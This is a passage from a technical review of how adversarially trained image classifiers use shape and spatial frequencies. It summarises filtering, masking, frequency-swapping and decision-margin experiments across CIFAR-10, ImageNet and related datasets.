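Kim and colleagues tested the same twelve networks with cue-conflict images and REFINED-BIAS, so the disagreement between the two results must come from the tests.

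Other evidence is independent of the release. Zhang and Zhu trained their networks before it existed, and Chen and colleagues trained their own robust ResNet-50 with the same norm and budget as one of Salman and colleagues' networks. The two networks' shape biases differ by only about five points, much less than the rise of more than 40 points over standard training. The robust XCiTs are also independent, though their comparison has the recipe problem.

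### Newer robust networks

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tests another separately trained robust network, though its main subject is a training method that imitates how vision develops in childhood. Networks trained with this method had a higher shape bias than the robust network, which stayed well below the human range. The internal features of these networks grouped pictures by object shape, while those of the standard and robust networks grouped them mainly by scene. The shape-bias comparison used only one trained network of each kind, but the results suggest that a robust network can favour shape in its answers and still organise pictures internally much as a standard network does.

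In 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested four robust networks, including the much newer designs ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Their test measures how well the networks agree with people, not how much they rely on shape or texture. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures that one robust network confidently put in one class, such as "lion", and another confidently put in a different class, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

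On images made so that two networks would disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two networks, but the narrow range shows that no network matched people much better than the others.

Seventeen other robust ImageNet networks provide a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. When each of the original four networks was tested on pictures made with the other three, ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L did, despite having the lowest accuracy under attack. Reznik and colleagues caution that they didn't control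 the training recipes and had only one trained copy of each network. They also tested no standard networks, so the results can't show whether adversarial training moved these newer architectures closer to people or further away.

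## Filtering and masking spatial frequencies

Gavrikov and colleagues' explanation is that robust networks ignore rapid changes in brightness and use slower ones. Experimenters can test this directly because they can control spatial frequency exactly, unlike shape or texture. The frequency of a wave in an image is the number of cycles, from light to dark and back, that it completes across the frame. A wave with 2 cycles per image might separate a dark animal from a bright sky, while one with 100 might be part of the animal's fur. Each doubling of the frequency is an octave.

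Experimenters have two main ways to find out which spatial frequencies a classifier uses. In filtering, they remove one band of frequencies from the picture, as Zhang and Zhu did with Caltech-256 photographs, and measure how much accuracy drops. In masking, they add random noise that contains only frequencies from one band. If weak noise in a band ruins recognition, they infer that the network uses that band.

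### Why the two methods can disagree

Suppose a classifier adds two numbers, one from an image's low spatial frequencies and one from its high frequencies. The low-frequency number is +3 for cats and −3 for dogs. The high-frequency number is only +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but the classifier multiplies it by 10, so cats score 4 and dogs score −4. Filtering out the high frequencies changes the scores to 3 and −3, which causes no errors. Masking them instead, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the high-frequency number, lowers accuracy to about 66%, because the classifier multiplies the noise by 10 as well. The same noise in the low-frequency number causes almost no errors. Filtering therefore suggests that the classifier can do without the high frequencies, while masking suggests that they matter most.

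A classifier that recognises a fabric by averaging a fine weave over a thousand places would lose little accuracy to masking noise, because averaging cancels the noise, but it would fail if a filter removed the weave. Filtering therefore measures reliance, while masking measures something closer to sensitivity.

As in the cat-and-dog example, most of the contrast in photographs is at low spatial frequencies, so noise of a fixed strength is much stronger relative to the picture at high frequencies than at low ones. Filtering tests have a separate complication, because removing the low frequencies leaves a photograph very faint, and robust ImageNet networks do badly on faint pictures whatever frequencies they contain.

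### Noise at one frequency at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, first checked that both low and high spatial frequencies contain useful information. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Networks could reach above 30% accuracy with only low frequencies, which reduced the images to patches of colour. They could reach above 50% with only high frequencies, although the images looked almost blank until Yin and colleagues raised the contrast.

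Networks trained on unfiltered images do not learn to classify from high spatial frequencies alone. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper found that a standard ResNet-50 kept only about 1% of its clean accuracy, on average, on images with the low frequencies removed. Robust ResNet-50s kept close to 0%, but the standard network's result was already so low that they could not have done much worse.

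Yin and colleagues then compared three wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one trained on pictures with Gaussian noise. They added a single wave to each test picture, one frequency and direction at a time, with an ℓ2 length of 4 in each colour channel. Across the 1,024 pixels in a channel, the typical change is 4/√1,024 = 0.125, or about 32 of the 255 brightness steps. The standard network was very vulnerable to every frequency except the lowest. The other two did much better than the standard network against high frequencies and slightly worse against the lowest.

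A second test used random noise from a whole band, with a length of 8. The lowest band contained only uniform shifts in brightness and waves with at most one cycle in each direction. In this band, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either other network. In the high bands, the standard network had the highest error rate by a wide margin. The low-band comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard network's error rate on clean pictures (3.7%) was already less than a third of the robust network's (12.8%). Noise this slow also just changes the tint or adds gradual shading, so a network's response to it reveals little about its use of shape.

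Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test pictures with common kinds of damage, gives a fuller comparison. Yin and colleagues also included a network with a filter in front of it that deletes rapid waves:

| Test pictures | Standard | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
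| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% |

Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, and the robust network was more accurate than the standard one on both, despite its lower accuracy on clean images. Fog mostly affects low frequencies, and the robust network trailed by 17 points on it, about twice the gap on clean images. It trailed by only 5 points on low-contrast images, so low contrast did not especially hurt it on this dataset. The last two columns show that a network can develop similar strengths and weaknesses without adversarial training.

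Frequency alone does not predict how well a network will handle image corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more tolerant of low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on images with the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has a spatial structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks, so a network that tolerates a masking test in one frequency band may not tolerate other changes in that band.

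Yin and colleagues also examined the frequencies of successful PGD attacks. Attacks on the standard network were spread across the whole spectrum, while attacks on the robust network were concentrated at low frequencies, much as natural images are. Removing high frequencies may not protect a standard network because, as they point out, it is vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker could use lower ones.

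### Hybrid pictures

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, used filtering to test which frequencies a network relies on more. They combined the low spatial frequencies of an image from one class with the high spatial frequencies of an image from another. The mixing frequency is the boundary between the two ranges. When it is very low, nearly everything comes from the second image, and a network usually assigns the second image's class. As it rises, the answers shift to the first image's class. Li and colleagues recorded the reversal frequency, which is the mixing frequency at which the two answers are equally likely. A network with a lower reversal frequency gives more weight to low frequencies.

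They first applied the test to a ResNet-18 trained to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures while also matching activity in the visual cortex of mice. Its reversal frequency was 0.371 of the highest frequency the pictures can contain, or about 5.9 cycles across a 32-pixel picture. For an ordinary ResNet-18, it was 0.528, or about 8.4 cycles. The first network was also harder to attack, since the smallest change that fooled it averaged 3.09/255, compared with 1.34/255 for the ordinary network.

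Li and colleagues then tested colour CIFAR-10 networks, including six with standard training, seven with adversarial training and two trained to withstand common kinds of image damage. All the robust networks had lower reversal frequencies than the standard ones, and the attacks that fooled them had more low-frequency power. Networks that took larger attacks to fool also tended to be fooled by lower-frequency attacks. Most of the networks came from RobustBench and were not built to differ only in their training, so the comparison shows a consistent association but does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

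To test whether low frequencies could themselves provide robustness, they put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network normally. They chose a blur that gave the network a clean accuracy of about 90%, similar to that of the robust networks. They report that blurring defended against both attacks and common kinds of image damage.

It is easy to see why a blur would make some attacks harder. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

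exp(−2π²s²f²)

Li and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s = 1.5 pixels. A wave with 8 cycles across a 32-pixel image has a frequency of f = 0.25 cycles per pixel, and the blur reduces it to about 6% of its original strength. An attacker would have to make that wave about 16 times as strong for the same change to reach the network. A wave with 2 cycles keeps 84% of its strength, so the blur offers little protection against low-frequency attacks. A blurred network might therefore be robust for a different reason than an adversarially trained one.

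Two other results from Li and colleagues also suggest a looser link between frequency and robustness. When they trained a VGG-19 to match recordings from monkeys instead of mice, the average size of the smallest successful attack grew from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255. But the frequency below which half of the attack's power lay fell only from 0.316 to 0.306 cycles per pixel, well within the spread between images. On ImageNet, two adversarially trained networks relied more on low frequencies but did worse than the standard network on corrupted images, which Li and colleagues attribute to the two networks' low accuracy on clean images.

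Other measurements also show that robust networks shift towards low frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that individual units in robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. However, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, split input gradients into frequencies and found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method. Results from CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for ImageNet.

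### Critical-band masking

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used masking to compare 76 networks with 14 people. Their method, critical-band masking, began in hearing research:

1. Convert 1,100 ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday categories to greyscale, and reduce their contrast to 20% so that strong noise does not push pixels past black or white.
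2. Add Gaussian noise from a single octave. There are seven octaves, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image, and four noise strengths: 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16.
3. In each octave, find the weakest noise that brings accuracy down to 50%.
4. Turn this threshold into a sensitivity score. A threshold of 0.02 scores 4, and each doubling of the noise lowers the score by 1. The score is 0 if accuracy stays above 50% even with the strongest noise.
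5. Fit a bell curve to the seven scores.

The curve is A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²), where x counts octaves from the lowest band, A is the height of the peak, μ its position and σ its spread. Subramanian and colleagues call the range under the curve the observer's channel and define its bandwidth as the full width at half the peak height. The curve falls to half its height where (x − μ)² / 2σ² = ln 2, which is a distance of σ√(2 ln 2) = σ√(ln 4) on either side of the peak. The bandwidth is therefore

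2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.355σ octaves

The human channel was about 1 octave wide (σ = 0.42, and 2.355 × 0.42 ≈ 1). It peaked at about 40 cycles per image and ran from roughly 28 to 56. A standard ResNet-50's channel was about 4 octaves wide (σ = 1.69), and Subramanian and colleagues report widths of 2.3 to 6.0 octaves across all the networks. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to impair people's recognition can therefore still make a network fail.

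The human bandwidth of 1.00 octaves is approximate, because two points determine most of the fitted curve's shape. The curve has a height of about 2 in the octaves centred on 28 and 56 cycles and practically 0 in the other five. Fitting a separate curve for each person and averaging the widths gives 1.43 octaves. By either estimate, the human channel is clearly narrower than the networks'.

Subramanian and colleagues tested ten ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained with different ℓ2 budgets, and found that networks trained with larger budgets had wider spatial-frequency channels. They conclude that adversarial training makes networks harder to attack but less like people in channel width.

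In the same study, networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias across all 76 networks. Adversarial training doesn't fit this pattern, because it raises shape bias while widening the channel. The correlation across all the networks therefore can't explain why robust networks favour shape.

The link to robustness is weaker still. Among the adversarially trained networks, bandwidth, peak frequency and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. But there were at most ten of these networks, and with ten, three measures unrelated to robustness would account for a third of the variation by chance, on average. The attack was also unusually large, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis at the more common 4/255,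 bandwidth was no longer significantly related to robustness among these networks. They suspect that the weaker attack failed to separate the networks because even mild adversarial training protected against it.

### The problem with 20% contrast

Robust ImageNet networks recognise low-contrast pictures poorly even without added noise, which can distort the masking test because its threshold is fixed at 50% accuracy. A network that starts at 90% has to lose 40 points to reach the threshold, while one that starts at 55% has to lose only 5. Weak noise in almost any octave could lower the second network's accuracy by 5 points, so its channel would look wide even if it used the same frequencies as the first.

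Subramanian and colleagues could not test the most robust networks. Their supplement lists the ResNet-50s with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5 among those that scored below 50% without noise. Yet the main text gives a bandwidth of 5.98 octaves, the widest in the reported range, for the network with a budget of 1. It is unclear how they obtained this value.

Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network's accuracy by its own accuracy on the low-contrast pictures without noise. The threshold is then half of the network's noise-free accuracy, which is 45% for the first network above and 27.5% for the second. They also tested every combination of octave and strength on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, instead of about 30, and scored answers against 1,000 classes instead of 16. With 30 pictures, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 9 points, which is enough to move a threshold by chance.

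Both studies tested the same family of ResNet-50s. The first column of widths below comes from the σ values in the original supplement, except for the disputed figure at a budget of 1:

| ℓ2 budget | Bandwidth, original test | Bandwidth, normalised test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 octaves | 5.7 octaves |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
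| 3 | Too inaccurate to test | 7.5 |
| 5 | Too inaccurate to test | 7.9 |

After the correction, the channel still widens by about two octaves between budgets of 0 and 0.25, then levels off, even though clean accuracy and shape bias keep changing a great deal. Most ℓ∞-trained networks have channels in the same range, 7.4 to 7.9 octaves wide, with one outlier of 10.5 at a budget of 4/255.

The test spans only seven octaves, so a width of 7.9 octaves is an extrapolation, and it means that the network was about equally sensitive to noise at all the frequencies tested. A peak frequency means little for such a flat curve, and the fitted peaks jump between 33 and 58 cycles per image at ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and above, with no steady move towards low frequencies. Masking therefore neither confirms nor refutes the shift that Yin and colleagues and Li and colleagues found, because a network can become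 relatively more sensitive to low-frequency noise while remaining sensitive to high-frequency noise, which would flatten the curve.

Subramanian and colleagues found that peak sensitivity to noise rose with robustness, but normalisation changes this result too. In the normalised test, peak sensitivity stays at 1.00 up to an ℓ2 budget of 1, then drops to 0.60 and 0.55 at larger budgets. The earlier rise may have come from the low starting accuracy. But so many networks scored exactly 1 that Gavrikov and Keuper suspect a fault in the measure.

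In their appendix, they ran the original procedure on their collection of 48 ResNet-50s. With 16 categories and the fixed threshold, they found no reasonable correlation between any property of the channel and how well the networks generalised, except among the adversarially trained ones. With normalisation added, only peak frequency correlated with accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images, and this correlation depended mostly on a tail of adversarially trained networks. The measurements from the 16-category and 1,000-class versions also didn't correlate with each other, so neither version reliably measures an individual network's channel.

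The test fails when it keeps the fixed threshold but scores networks against 1,000 classes. Every octave then counts as critical, so the fit assigns the same bandwidth of 11,295 octaves to the standard ResNet-50 and all fifteen networks in the adversarial group.

The training recipe affects bandwidth as much as the attack does. Ten modern recipes without adversarial training gave ResNet-50 normalised widths of 3.7 to 4.7 octaves, one to two octaves narrower than the original recipe. One sentence in the main text places adversarially trained networks at the lowest bandwidths, but the table of measurements places them at the highest. The best-supported conclusion is that moderate adversarial training makes this one family of ResNet-50s sensitive to noise over a wider range of frequencies, relative to their accuracy on faint pictures. Normalisation can't show whether this holds at full contrast,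 where the networks may use different evidence.

### Training networks to use chosen frequencies

If robust networks depend on low frequencies, that dependence might cause their robustness, or something else might cause both. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* by training networks to use particular frequency bands and then attacking them.

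Shao and colleagues started from neural guidance, in which a network learns to classify pictures while also matching recordings of human brain activity. Networks guided by later stages of the visual system are harder to attack. For each guided and control network, they measured the share of a successful attack's power in each octave of spatial frequency. They treat this share as a measure of reliance, but it measures sensitivity. Gains in robustness correlated closely with the share in the human channel, between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98). They also correlated positively with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and negatively with the share between 56 and 112 (−0.81).

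For the causal test, Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with phase-scrambled versions. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of every wave but shifts its position at random, which makes the affected frequencies meaningless. They left one band intact, so only that band carried information about the class in those pictures. The method combines filtering and masking because it removes information and replaces it with interference.

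One version left only the human channel intact, and another left only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more matched blurs used in earlier studies by keeping a wider range of low frequencies, which included part of the human channel. Shao and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and measured accuracy on unscrambled pictures under PGD attacks with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The frequencies of the attacks confirmed that training had shifted the networks towards the intended bands.

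Training towards the human channel made networks less robust, and scrambling more pictures reduced robustness further. Training towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly. Networks trained on a mix of pictures, some keeping the human channel and others the lowest frequencies, were also less robust than ordinarily trained ones. The near-perfect correlation for the human channel was therefore not causal.

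Shao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, scrambling only the band in question. Robustness fell when they scrambled the human channel and fell further when they scrambled frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Low frequencies seem to contribute to robustness, although a network that loses one band may compensate by using more of the fragile high frequencies.

In a comparison with matched training, larger shifts towards low frequencies did not bring larger gains in robustness. This is the strongest evidence against low-frequency reliance being the main source of the neurally guided networks' robustness. One network trained towards low frequencies shifted up to four times as far as the guided networks, but was only as robust as a guided network that had barely shifted. Another shifted about twice as far and was no more robust than any of the seven guided networks.

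The small gains also depended on the method. When Shao and colleagues filtered the training pictures instead of scrambling them, the shifts were less precise and robustness didn't improve. In a conference abstract, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) used filtering and a noise-based method and report no gain in any condition.

None of these networks were adversarially trained, so the study provides no direct evidence about why adversarially trained networks are robust. It also used only one small architecture and changed the networks only through their training images. A built-in blur like the one Li and colleagues used might have a larger effect, though Shao and colleagues note that it also alters the gradients an attacker uses.

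Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements fill part of this gap because they include adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Their low-frequency score, based on blurred images, was 0.74 for a network trained with AugMix alone and 0.72 for one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Under a weak ℓ∞ attack of 0.5/255, the AugMix network classified 31% of images correctly and the adversarially trained network 61%. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had the highest low-frequency score of all 48 networks, 0.84, and was also much easier to attack than the adversarially trained one.

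The shift towards low frequencies is therefore probably more a by-product of adversarial training than the cause of the robustness. Photographs have little contrast at high frequencies, so a small perturbation can reverse many of the patterns there, and adversarial training has to make the network ignore them. It also has to make the network ignore faint patterns at low frequencies, which training on blurred or scrambled pictures does not require. A direct test would be to train adversarially on pictures with their low and high frequencies swapped. If the network then relied on high frequencies and was still robust, its robustness could not come from relying on low frequencies.

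## Distance to the decision boundary and the effect of the training data

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained networks both normally and adversarially on images whose low and high spatial frequencies they had swapped. They measured how far an image has to move in a chosen set of directions before the network's prediction changes. A short distance means the network is sensitive to those directions, and a very long one means it practically ignores them.

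### Margins in chosen directions

For a picture x and a set of directions S, such as all the waves in one frequency band, the margin is

margin of x in S = smallest ‖δ‖₂ with δ in S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

where F(x) is the label. For a linear classifier that outputs the sign of w·x, this equals

|w·x| / ‖P_S(w)‖₂

where P_S(w) is the part of the weight vector w that lies in S.

Suppose such a classifier computes 2a + 0.1b, where a is a picture's broad contrast and b is its fine detail, and a positive total means cat. A picture with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 2.1. To reach the decision boundary, a alone would have to fall by 2.1/2 = 1.05, or b alone by 2.1/0.1 = 21. The margin along b is therefore 20 times the margin along a, and this ratio is the same for every picture because the score cancels out when one margin is divided by the other. If the weight on b were zero, the margin along b would be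 infinite because changing b would not affect the score.

Margins also limit what filtering can do. Deleting the fine detail is a change of length 1 along b, far less than the margin of 21, so it can't flip the label. But a short margin doesn't show that the classifier relies on a feature. The margin along a is only 1.05, yet deleting a leaves a score of 0.1 and the same label.

The measured distance also depends on the choice of directions. Lowering a and b equally flips the label after a distance of 1.41, which hides that the classifier barely uses b. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw the same effect in a deep network trained on 100-dimensional data in which one direction separated the classes and the other 99 held noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in three random directions chosen to exclude it. In three random directions that could partly overlap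 with it, the median was only 27.9.

### Margins by frequency on three datasets

For photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. They moved a window from the lowest to the highest frequencies and searched for the smallest combination of waves within it that changed the label. They searched with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary under that approximation. DeepFool can miss a closer boundary, so the true margins may be shorter than the measured ones.

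Standard networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had short margins at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were much more even across frequencies, which suggests that those networks used the whole spectrum. Other architectures showed similar patterns on each dataset, but margins along random directions did not differ in this way.

Adversarial training lengthened the margins on all three datasets, most at high frequencies. This is weaker evidence of a shift in which frequencies the network relies on for MNIST and ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the high-frequency margins were already the longest, so doubling every margin would also have increased them the most. On CIFAR-10, margins that had been roughly level across frequencies now rose steeply with frequency, because the robust network had stopped responding to fine detail that the standard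 one used.

### Swapping frequencies before training

These patterns could come from the pictures or from a built-in bias of convolutional networks. To separate the two, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the waves in every training and test picture. In a 32 × 32 picture, the strength of wave (i, j) becomes the strength of wave (31 − i, 31 − j), so broad shading turns into fine chequering. The swap is reversible and preserves the ℓ2 distance between any two pictures. The short margins would stay at low frequencies if networks had a fixed bias toward them, but would move to high frequencies if the margins followed the class information.

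On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins moved, although the new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. On CIFAR-10, standard training showed no obvious reversal because the margins had already been nearly level, but the reversal was clear after adversarial training. The attacks generated during training also shifted from low frequencies on ordinary images to high frequencies on frequency-swapped images.

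The accuracies show how well the networks coped. The attacks used ℓ2 budgets of 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet:

| Data and network | Standard, original | Standard, swapped | Robust, original (clean / attacked) | Robust, swapped (clean / attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.3% / 76.0% | 98.3% / 74.7% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% / 80.3% | 98.8% / 82.0% |
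| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 88.7% | 82.2% / 52.4% | 73.6% / 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 91.2% | 82.9% / 54.9% | 78.3% / 42.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 68.1% | 57.9% / 35.2% | – |

On MNIST, networks became about as robust when swapping low and high frequencies moved the useful information to high frequencies, so robustness doesn't require low frequencies as such. On CIFAR-10, the swap lowered accuracy under attack by 13 to 15 points. Because the swap preserves distances between images, a perfect learner would have lost nothing, so the loss must come from the architecture or the training settings, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune for swapped images. They also stopped training on swapped ImageNet early to save computation, which may explain part of the 8-point drop there.

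### What happens when a band disappears from the training data

Deleting frequencies from the images gives a second check. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest 16 × 16 block of frequencies. Its margins in high-frequency directions became very large, and it still classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on ordinary images scored only 27.5% on the filtered ones. It had come to depend on fine detail, even though training without that detail lowers accuracy by only about three points. A few more epochs of training on filtered images erased this second network's sensitivity to high frequencies.

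A network can have a large margin in a frequency band that contains useful information. Standard MNIST networks ignore high frequencies, but a ResNet-18 trained on digits with their low frequencies removed reached 98.7% accuracy on test digits filtered the same way.

Adversarial training alters the pictures much less than a filter does. On CIFAR-10, the attacks contained hardly any high-frequency energy, yet the margins grew most in the high-frequency directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to training being very sensitive to small changes in the examples. On one synthetic dataset, a network nearly ignored a simple feature when its size was below 0.2 and used a complicated alternating pattern instead, but it switched abruptly to the simple feature once the size passed 0.5. In another test, they replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures with attacked versions and fine-tuned a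 network on the result. The boundary moved far away from those 100 pictures in the attacked directions, but not from the other pictures.

The missing high-frequency energy may have a less surprising explanation. If the network stops using a fragile pattern as soon as an attack exploits it, changing that pattern soon no longer helps the attack. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) added an artificial pattern to CIFAR-10 that perfectly predicted the label, then ran single-step adversarial training. When the pattern was weaker than the attack budget, the network did not use it and was about as accurate as one trained without it. A pattern's strength relative to the budget therefore matters whatever its frequency.

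### Attack frequencies in different datasets

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by examining the attacks. They computed how strongly a ResNet-18's top score responded to each frequency in a perturbation, averaged over the test images. In standard CIFAR-10 networks, the response was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted it toward lower ones. In Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks, it was already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further there.

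They also confined attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency ones against the robust network. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved resistance across the frequency spectrum but did not reverse the ranking of high- and low-frequency attacks. VGG-16 networks and ℓ2 attacks gave similar results. The ℓ2 check is useful because ℓ∞ attacks take the sign of the gradient, which creates some high-frequency content.

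The datasets also differ in how much a network needs low frequencies during training. When Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies from training images, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10.

Later work broadly supports the difference between datasets. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while Tiny ImageNet networks are much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares a standard and a robust ImageNet vision transformer. Attacks on the standard transformer had less high-frequency content than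 attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, but more middle-frequency content than attacks on the robust transformer. This is consistent with a modest shift toward lower frequencies in robust ImageNet networks. Krishnamachari and colleagues found standard ImageNet networks sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, so "already low" is too strong a description of all of them.

### The architecture still matters

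The swapping experiment shows that the data can move the margins, but it does not rule out an influence from the architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered attacked pictures and found that the harmful changes lay mainly at middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, but at low and middle frequencies for vision transformers trained on the same datasets. Part of this difference could come from enlarging the small pictures for the transformers, if they did so, as is common with these designs, because enlarging a picture moves its detail towards the low end of the new frequency scale.

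Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*. They built many simple, noisy datasets, each with two classes separated by a single wave. Several modern convolutional networks fitted almost all the training examples in every dataset, but did well on new examples only for some waves. Removing the pooling layers, which shrink a network's internal maps, largely evened out these differences.

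They then worked out each architecture's preferred directions from its untrained gradients. In one test, they added a faint pattern that encoded the label to each CIFAR-10 training picture. ResNet-18 learned the pattern and failed on ordinary pictures when the pattern lay in a direction the network favoured, but it learned to recognise the pictures almost as if the pattern weren't there when the direction was a disfavoured one. Reversing the data along the architecture's preferred directions also lowered test accuracy considerably, whereas swapping frequencies lowered the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 networks by only a point or two. Convolutional networks therefore have built-in preferences, but "low frequencies first" is a poor description of them.

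### Signal strength and noise

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, used fully controlled images to test what makes a network use one pattern rather than another. They drew ten features (three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles) on black backgrounds and gave each class a particular pair, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. After training ResNet-18s on these images, they showed the networks pairs of features from different classes and counted how often each feature determined the prediction.

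Features that covered more pixels won more often. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed. Noisy features won less often. This was true of a circle if its hue varied, if its colour was closer to that of another class's circle, or if it was missing from some of its class's training pictures. With size and noise controlled, there was no consistent preference for shape, texture or colour.

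However, networks can rely on a small feature over a much larger one if the small one is more consistent. Wolff and Wolff trained networks on MNIST digits in which the position of a single pixel indicated the class. The networks learned the pixel and failed on digits without it. They learned the digits only when Wolff and Wolff restricted training to very similar-looking examples of each one.

The same reasoning applies to the cue-conflict test. When Wolff and Wolff blanked out the textured background in the test images, the shape bias of an unchanged standard ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 66%. Also shrinking the objects to half size raised it to 88%, although fewer answers then matched either cue. Removing the background alone raised shape bias nearly as much as adversarial training did on the original images, so a network's shape bias, whether low or high, is not a fixed property of the network.

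None of their networks were adversarially trained, and the experiment varied a feature's area rather than its contrast. Still, the result suggests how an attacker might change what a network relies on. The attacker weakens every pattern it can reach, so the network may rely on a smaller pattern with strong contrast instead of a faint texture that covers the whole picture and would otherwise dominate because of its area. Repeating the experiment with adversarial training and varying both area and contrast would test this.

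### Margins without a frequency scale

Later margin tests use different directions. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) describes a search limited to the directions in which the data vary most, whatever their frequency. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used the network to find the directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on.

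In the standard ResNet-50, a change of length 0.25 in even the tenth-closest direction reduced accuracy from 95% to 10%. In the robust one, a change of length 0.5 reduced accuracy from 91% to 65% in the closest direction, but only to 87% in the fourth-closest. The standard network therefore has close decision boundaries in far more directions than the robust one. The training method affected these distances more than the choice between two residual architectures did. Paiton and colleagues did not sort the directions by spatial frequency, so their results do not show whether robust training mainly removes sensitivity to fine detail.

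### What "low frequencies" can mean

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training shifts networks toward low frequencies, since standard networks respond to fine detail that robust ones ignore. On ImageNet, standard networks already have much of this preference. The claim that robust models use low frequencies is false for images with their low and high frequencies swapped, where robust networks' margins are small in high-frequency directions.

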